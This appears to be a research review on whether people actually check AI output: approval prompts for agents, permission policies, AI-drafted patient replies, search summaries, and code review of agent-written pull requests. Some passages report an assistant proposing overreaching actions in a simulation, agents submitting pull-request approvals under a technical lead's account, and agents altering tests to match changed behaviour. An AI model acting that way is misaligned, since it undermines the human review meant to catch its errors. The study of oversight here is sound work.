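Approval prompts often give people little to read. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Products usually reserve richer displays, such as previews of the lines an edit would change, for file edits and plans.

Even a careful reader can't judge some commands, such as `npm test`, from the one line shown in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

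A request can also be dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

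Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information would help by asking 80 volunteers to judge requests like this one. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
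| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the fullest prompt as with the shortest. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 points and approvals of safe ones by only 6, so people weren't just rejecting more of everything. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but the estimated difference between the last two prompts ranged from a 20-point drop in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise.

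This is good evidence that the content of a prompt matters, but the people in the experiment had only to judge requests, and half of them were unsafe. A busy developer who almost never sees an unsafe request would probably read less closely. The richer prompts were also more demanding and took about twice as long as the shortest one. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a working day.

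### Fewer prompts, or rules set in advance

People might pay more attention to each prompt if agents asked for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts on 113 people who didn't work in software.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and other errands. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7 were overreach, or actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions. Every approval prompt described the action in plain language.

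One group approved or refused each action. In the second, an AI model let some actions run and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote their own policies before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Automatic handling | Wrote a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
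| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote a policy blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20 points lower than that of the people who approved each action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than the automatic group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

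People in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions those rules sent back to them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. That could explain part of the high approval rate, but not the low share of overreach blocked, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap in the original random sample. Perhaps writing a policy made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment didn't test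 this.

People evidently read these prompts. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Someone clicking by reflex would have approved both. People may have done better here than in Anthropic's test because the session was short and the descriptions were clear.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, but a person might have wanted $12 travel insurance once the assistant suggested it. The share of overreaching actions that people blocked is therefore a less strict measure of review than the catch rate for clearly dangerous commands.

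People who saw fewer prompts didn't refuse more. The automatic group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 seconds in the group asked to approve every action, yet it approved slightly more of the overreach. Each person spent only about two minutes on decisions, so they had little time to get tired, and the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would help over a full working day.

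The model in the automatic group flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three actions that the tasks required. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three required actions. Instead, the model asked people to decide, and they let 46% of the overreach through.

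## What do ready-made drafts and default settings do to checking?

An approval prompt at least stops people for a decision. Many AI tools instead supply a default, which is what people get if they change nothing. For example, a doctor may open a patient's message and find a reply already written below it, and someone who types a question into Google may see an AI-written summary above the links.

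The main study of ready-made drafts found that doctors missed most of the errors in them. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the drafts made the doctors less careful. There is better evidence that defaults change what people look at. In randomised experiments, people opened fewer websites when Google showed an AI summary, and programmers were less likely to find one of two planted bugs when the file containing it came last.

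### How a default can affect checking

The simplest way ready-made drafts and default settings affect checking is through effort. Sending a draft takes one click, while replacing it takes minutes. A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to work out what the patient needs, but a doctor who is given a draft can send it without doing so. Default settings work in a similar way. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so users have to switch it off to see most approval prompts.

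Defaults can also cause anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to their starting point. A doctor who reads a draft suggesting that a child has a stomach bug may improve the advice about fluids without asking what else could explain the symptoms. This can happen even if the doctor works hard on the draft.

Third, the order in which software shows items may affect how closely people check them. People tend to pay less attention to items later in a sequence, which psychologists call attention decrement. They may also use up their working memory, the limited information a person can hold in mind during a task. The first item the software shows may therefore get the closest look, even if a later one is riskier.

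### Draft replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

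In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 65% missed any given error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

Rubber-stamping can't explain all of the misses. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20%, or four physicians, edited the draft but left the error in. We would expect this from anchoring, although some of them may have changed only the greeting.

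In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

However, Biro and colleagues showed every physician a draft for every message, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistakes without one. A tired physician writing from scratch could also overlook a blood clot or rely on outdated vaccination advice. No real patients were at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual.

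Physicians in real clinics seem less willing to accept ready-made drafts as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including pilots in working clinics. Physicians in those pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

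Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own.

If so, a draft saves time mainly for physicians who send it with few changes. Busy physicians then have a reason to use drafts and not check them too closely. Frequent editing in the pilots is mildly reassuring, but the simulation shows that people can edit a draft without finding its errors.

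### Summaries above the search results

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google's AI Overviews appear in ordinary search results, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. Each overview summarises information from several websites and links to some of them, and readers can follow those links to check the summary.

Few people check AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary.

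| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew only observed these searches, and Google doesn't show summaries at random. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when a war ended may need only a sentence, while someone who types a shop's name probably wants its website.

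In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tried to account for such differences by adjusting for the length and form of each search and for each person's general habits. The gap remained, but they said they still couldn't make a causal claim.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, varied the default at random. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third used Google's conversational search instead.

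When a search triggered a summary, people clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times if they could see the summary and 0.61 times if the extension hid it. They clicked on no outside websites in 72% of these searches with the summary visible and 54% with it hidden. When a search didn't trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

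The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where hiding the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding a summary further down did not change clicks. This suggests that position matters, but Google chose where each summary went, so the lower ones may have appeared for different kinds of questions.

However, clicks are a rough measure of checking. When there is no summary, people usually click to find an answer, not to verify one. The fall in clicks therefore reflects both people who stopped checking and people who got the answer they wanted from the summary.

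Clicks on the summary's own sources come closer to checking. Pew's figure for these is 1%, while Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks in their data. But even someone who opens a source may do so to read more about the subject and never compare it with the summary.

People can also check a summary without clicking a source. They might already know the subject, run a second search or compare the summary with the snippets below it. Comparing snippets has limits, because 29.8% of the websites that summaries cite don't appear among the first-page results, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

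Pew probably missed some clicks too. Its researchers collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, and checked whether the next address each person visited was among the links on those pages. They included only the first three sources in each summary.

More clicking wouldn't always be better, because most searches have low stakes and many summaries aren't worth the effort of checking. People in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw summaries. But people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they believe it, and neither study measured how often that happened.

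### Documents and programs that look finished

A formatted report or a working app may also seem to need less checking than a few paragraphs of chat because it looks more finished, even if the same model made both.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence of this from 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, in one week of January 2026. An AI model labelled which of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, appeared in each conversation. About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

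| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| User clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| User specified a format | +14.5 points |
| User refined the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
| User questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| User checked facts | −3.7 points |
| User pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

In conversations with artifacts, people put more work into directing Claude but questioned the result slightly less. The differences are small but still surprising, because across the whole sample, people who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't. Conversations with artifacts had more refining, so we might have expected more questioning too.

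Anthropic suggests that people may see polished work and assume it is complete, but it only observed these conversations and didn't vary how finished the output looked. Someone designing a web page may also have few facts to check, and someone who asks for a program can test it by running it. Running the program is often a better check than asking Claude to explain itself, but the labelling model would have missed it because it was given only what people typed to Claude.

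A fairer comparison would give people the same content in a plain and a polished form, with the same planted errors in both.

### The first file in a code review

Code review offers a cleaner test, because researchers can change the order of the files without changing the code. GitHub and similar tools list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) first looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. Files that came later in a pull request received fewer comments than earlier ones. This held after they adjusted for how many lines had changed, how many people commented and whether the file was a test.

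That part of the study was observational, and alphabetical order isn't random. A file's name reflects what the file does, so files near the top may differ from those near the bottom in ways the adjustments missed.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug that the participants hadn't been told about. One bug was a condition that left out a case, so customers at membership level 2 didn't get their discount. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that keeps a program from continuing into the next case. Without it, the program multiplied the cost of shipping to the UK twice.

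Chance decided which of the two files came first.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount case | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it came last, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller difference for the missing `break` could easily be noise, so the experiment clearly shows an effect for only one kind of bug.

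Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But about 73% said the discount bug's place in the file order hadn't influenced whether they found it.

Attention might fade more over a long review than over one of five short files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for signs of this in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed the file was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

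That relationship is very weak and only observational. Only a large pull request has a thirtieth file, and large pull requests may be riskier for other reasons. The measure also seems too broad, since it implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all files. Some of the fixes may have been for problems that arose after the review.

The number of comments is a poor substitute for the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the same data, files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than other files, perhaps because reviewers could see that the code was difficult. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence of missed errors than their count of comments.

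In a study by Bouraffa and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 44.6% of reviewers departed from the default order, often to begin with the largest changes. The default probably matters most for reviewers who have no plan of their own.

### Reviews that start from an AI's review

Many programmers now begin a code review with a list of problems that an AI has found. The list could point them to errors they would have missed, or it could keep them from looking anywhere else.

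Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared these possibilities by having 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to faulty logic. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit, add to or discard. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted problem but presented as the AI's work.

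The researchers assigned each review to a condition, so developers who liked AI couldn't choose to use it. They also asked each developer to work in all three conditions. But some dropped out, and the researchers then kept only 72 of the 96 completed reviews so that each condition covered the same programs equally.

ChatGPT's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews typically ended up with reviews that covered 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. The first group kept most of ChatGPT's points and added very few of the planted problems it had missed.

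They could have done much better. A developer who found half of the problems alone and then added whatever ChatGPT found would have about 71% of them, if the two miss problems independently. The real figure would probably be lower, since people and AI models tend to find the same easy problems, but it should still be above 50%.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews focused their comments mostly near the places it had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers who worked alone. The ChatGPT-assisted reviews were longer and raised more issues, but the extra issues were mostly minor. ChatGPT had missed some serious bugs, including one that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

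A single comment doesn't seem to narrow people's attention in this way. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug. The comment reminded them to look for a type of bug they often forgot, without making them overlook other types. A full review may have a different effect because it looks complete.

Even the reviews that listed every planted problem didn't save the developers time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they submit their own, but didn't test this.

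## Has human review of code thinned as AI made code cheap to produce?

Coding agents have made pull requests easier to produce, but people still read at the same speed, so we might expect reviewers to read each change less carefully.

The evidence is mixed. In one study, people who reviewed many agent-written pull requests approved more of them over time and commented less. In another, the share of agent-written changes that merged without human review fell from over half to roughly the rate for human-written changes. Both findings can be true, because people can review more changes while examining each one less closely. Neither study measured how many errors the reviewers caught.

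### Review before coding agents

Code review was often thin before agents wrote much code. Programmers have an abbreviation for a cursory approval, LGTM ("looks good to me"). *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. The researchers read a selection of reviews by hand and found that superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with comments.

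Approving a change without comment isn't always careless, though. The study found no significant difference between changes reviewed with and without comments in how often developers reopened the related issues, which would be a sign that a change hadn't worked. However, changes approved without comments tended to receive more commits after approval.

Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* gives similar figures for pull requests merged since January 2023. Reviewers approved 46% without comment and another 19% with fewer than three words in total. Graphite sells software for managing pull requests, so it has an interest in showing that review needs improvement. Still, if agents have reduced review, there was little of it to begin with.

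### Reviewers who approve more over time

The main evidence of a decline comes from *Habituation at the Gate*. It uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on GitHub. The researchers followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in total.

These reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of their earliest tenth of reviews and 42.4% of their latest tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

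The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two extremes, and it gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. When the researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and weighted everyone equally, approval rose by about 6 points. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Something else that happened during 2025 could explain the rise in approval. To check, the researchers fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed. More experience went with more approval for 65% of reviewers, while later dates did so for only 46%, close to what we would expect by chance. This check is limited because everyone's experience grows over time, so the model can separate the two effects only when someone reviews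 at an uneven pace.

The researchers also checked whether the changes had become easier, but the median number of lines changed stayed flat. In the same projects, approval of agent-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everybody.

None of these checks rules out that the agents got better. Their makers updated them during 2025, and the number of lines in a change is a poor measure of whether it works. The researchers argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before, so they take the drop in comments as a sign of habituation. But reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong, and they would find less wrong with better code.

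In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, analysed the wording of comments in the same 11,429 reviews. The average comment stayed between 16 and 20 words long, and comments referred to particular pieces of code and asked for particular changes about as often as before. People commented less often, but their comments didn't become vaguer. This is consistent with the code having fewer problems, but also with reviewers reading some changes properly and approving others with little scrutiny.

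### Fewer agent changes merge unreviewed

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. The share for human-written changes held steady at about 14%. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and collected the history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026.

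The median time between opening and merging an agent-written change also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes slowed down too, from about five hours to eight.

Projects that skipped reviews seem to have chosen which kinds of change to leave unreviewed. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied only between 8% and 14%. Skipping review of the changes that seem safest makes sense if a review has to be worth the effort. But tests may be a poor choice, because an agent may change how a program behaves and then alter the test as well, as Osmani (2026) warns in *Agentic Code Review*.

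This trend is compatible with the rise in approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* tracked the decisions of people already reviewing agents' work, up to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues looked at whether anybody had reviewed a merged change, and the fall they found in unreviewed changes continued into early 2026. A project could begin requiring a review of every agent-written change while its reviewers approved those changes more and more readily.

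Reviews of AI-generated code can also take longer to settle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely, that the code needed more fixing, or that the AI didn't do what the reviewer asked the first time.

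### Who counts as a reviewer

The figures on unreviewed changes don't show who reviewed the others, but Agarwal and colleagues also recorded which people took part in discussing each merged change. They calculated the shares for each project, then averaged them across projects.

| People who took part | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer responsible for the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
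| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-written changes that nobody reviewed is much higher here than the 12% for February 2026 because this average includes the early months and weights all projects equally, regardless of size.

Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who told the agent to make the change counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as the author, someone other than the author looked at 65.5% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is treated as a tool and the developer as the author, someone else looked at only 25.4% of agent-written changes.

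Each view is right about some kinds of error. A developer who didn't write the code can spot faulty logic in it with fresh eyes. But if the developer misunderstood what the project needed and asked for the wrong thing, the agent's code will match the request, and the developer is unlikely to see a problem that a colleague might notice.

The choice of projects also matters a great deal. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. The pull requests came from AIDev, the collection used in *Habituation at the Gate*, and included unmerged ones.

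The result reversed in projects where the data included pull requests from both agents and people. There, 71% of the agent-written pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. By subtraction, about 74% of the agent-written pull requests in the remaining projects had no review. The overall figure of 61% is therefore heavily influenced by these remaining projects, which have no human-written pull requests in the data for comparison and may have reviewed very little of anything.

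But a review in these figures can come from another AI. In the projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, AI tools were the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed changes of each kind. People alone reviewed 8% of the reviewed agent-written changes, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. At least one person took part in about 30% of all pull requests of each kind.

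People took part equally often in reviewing agent-written and human-written changes, but about 26% of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments that Duma and colleagues counted included "lgtm" and "thanks", which aren't evidence of close reading.

Reviewing agents' code as carefully as people's code may also not be enough if agents make more mistakes. According to Osmani, CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that programmers had written with AI to 150 that people had written alone, and found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in those written with AI. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits from that finding.

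### What the records miss

Duma and colleagues had to count any pull request without recorded review activity as unreviewed, because their data could not show whether anyone had read it. Since a reviewer can read every line of a change and approve it without commenting, this method understates how much review takes place, for both human-written and agent-written changes.

Records can also show a human review that never took place. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, describes such a case at the company. Bashi AI was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. From 3 October 2026, its GitHub settings blocked any change to the main version of the code unless an account other than the author's had approved it.

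Over the next two weeks, 263 changes merged under this rule, excluding those from an automated updating tool. All had the required approval, but for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and a coding agent had submitted each of those approvals. Manji had personally made some of the decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

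Two engineers gave the other approvals, and one of them also relied on agents. This engineer had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer chose 3 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line.

On 14 October, one of the engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. In a study that counted comments, these reviews would look unusually thorough. They may have been careful, but if an agent drafted them, their length is not evidence of care.

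This was one startup with a three-person engineering team, and Manji both managed the engineers and wrote the paper. One case doesn't show how common such approvals are, but researchers who study public projects would have trouble spotting them because the agents used people's own accounts.

### What reviewers say they do

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 people with code review experience the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes, and 11% said they require less.

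The survey also asked what people would do if part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change until somebody settled the question, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Only 5.5% said they would approve the AI-written change and note the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the human-written one.

Tests also reassured reviewers less when an AI had written the code. Their most common reason to stop checking and approve a human-written change was that tests covered the risky behaviour, while for AI-written changes it was that they could reason through all the critical cases themselves.

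These answers describe how people think they review. The researchers found some participants by emailing people who had posted review comments, so the survey may have missed many who approve without commenting. The survey also compares AI-written code with human-written code, so it can't show whether people have become less strict over time. People who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the link was weak.

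An experiment casts some doubt on the answers. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This comes closer to measuring how often reviewers catch errors than anything in the GitHub studies, and it suggests that the difficulty of a change matters more than who wrote it.

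### Too much code, or code that is too easy to accept

Reviewers might examine each change less closely because they have too many to read. Someone with five hours a week for review can spend 30 minutes on each of 10 pull requests, but only 10 minutes on each of 30. The time per pull request would shrink even if approving a change were difficult.

Alternatively, reviewers might have enough time but not use it, because the code looks polished and approving it takes one click. The right fix depends on which explanation is true. An extra step before approval might slow down someone who approves out of habit, but it would take even more time from someone already overloaded.

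Agarwal and colleagues used an AI model to sort claims from 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then worked out by hand how the claims were related. Many writers said that having too many changes to review makes reviewers skim. Others said that clean, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less careful. These are programmers' opinions about the causes, and the researchers present them as hypotheses to test.

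Industry data mostly supports the volume explanation. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, and sponsored by CodeRabbit. Half said each developer had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

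About 82% of survey respondents said that developers on their teams still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers as their teams used more AI. Osmani reports that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Osmani believes that people couldn't keep up with reviews, and that nobody decided to stop doing them.

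That's plausible, because we would expect long delays from an overloaded team. But the pull requests in the Faros data also became about 51% larger, so each one was harder to check. Faros also found that incidents per pull request more than tripled. Worse code could cause that increase even if people reviewed it as carefully as before.

Unreviewed merges rose in the Faros data but fell in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, possibly because public projects can turn work away more easily than a company's engineers can refuse their colleagues' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 projects, in which one-time contributors' merge rate ended up about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. It also cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had policies on AI contributions. About three-quarters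 of those policies required a person to be involved.

Volume doesn't fully explain the lack of review, though. In May 2025, when unreviewed merging was common, the median agent-written change merged about 20 minutes after it was opened, too quickly to have been waiting for an overloaded reviewer. More likely, people thought these changes didn't need a review, or nothing required them to get one.

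In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in a person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which suggests a backlog. But if a backlog had made people approve changes hastily, we would expect them to have approved more human-written changes too, and they approved fewer. They may have hurried only through the agents' work, because they either trusted it more or cared less about it.

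Bashi AI tightened its rules for accepting code changes while producing more of them. In about the first ten weeks after the company created its code repository, only 127 of 391 merges had an approval from someone other than the author. Once GitHub enforced the rule requiring such an approval, every merge into the main version had one, even though the company was merging far more changes per week. But the rule didn't ensure that anyone read the code, and agents gave some of the approvals.

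GitHub also cancelled an approval whenever someone updated the pull request, even if the update only brought in other people's finished work. One engineer said re-approving an unchanged pull request took "close to zero effort" and added little. The same engineer found a problem by running an agent-written test five times. It failed three times, although GitHub's automatic check had passed.

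## Do people stop checking because it is convenient, or because the AI is usually right?

Code reviewers approved more of the agents' work as 2025 went on, but the agents were probably improving too. Perhaps people check less mainly because they seldom find anything wrong. In that case a smooth interface isn't the main cause, and checking less may even be sensible.

Reliability seems to matter. Recruiters in one experiment spent about 60% longer on each decision when their AI was less accurate. In a survey of people who use AI at work, respondents cited trust in the AI about twice as often as lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. But neither study varied how easy the AI's work was to accept, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Even when each person has a good reason to stop checking, the combined effect can still be harmful.

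### How a better AI can make checking a waste of time

Suppose a check costs $2 of a reviewer's time and finds half of the errors, and each error it finds saves $200. On average, the check saves the error rate × 0.5 × $200, which exceeds its cost when more than 2% of outputs are wrong.

| Outputs with errors | Cost of one check | Cost per 100 outputs if nobody checks | Cost per 100 outputs if someone checks them all |
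|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $1,000 | $700 |
| 2% | $2 | $400 | $400 |
| 1% | $2 | $200 | $300 |
| 1% | $0.50 | $200 | $150 |

If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, checking stops being worthwhile even though the interface hasn't changed. Cutting the cost of a check to 50 cents makes it worthwhile again, because the break-even error rate falls to 0.5%.

Less checking doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. If an AI has a 1% error rate and nobody checks its work, one error gets through per 100 outputs. If the error rate is 5% and someone checks every output but catches only half the errors, 2.5 get through.

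Checking can also be pointless because an AI is too unreliable. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares ignoring, trusting and verifying a result. Verifying is at least as good as ignoring when the chance that the result is right is at least c/V, where c is the cost of checking and V is the value of a correct result. It is at least as good as trusting when that chance is at most 1 − c/D, where D is the damage from relying on a wrong result. If a conclusive check costs $2, a correct result is worth $10 and a wrong one does $200 of damage, verifying makes sense when the chance of a correct result is between 20% and 99%. As the cost of checking rises, this range shrinks until no result is worth verifying.

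*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who skim an agent's changes. It calls shallow review rational when the consequences of missing a defect feel remote, and objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of whether people make less effort when an AI gets better is in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer.

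The study randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before reviewing the 32 applications that counted. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | AI over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
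| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | 30.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

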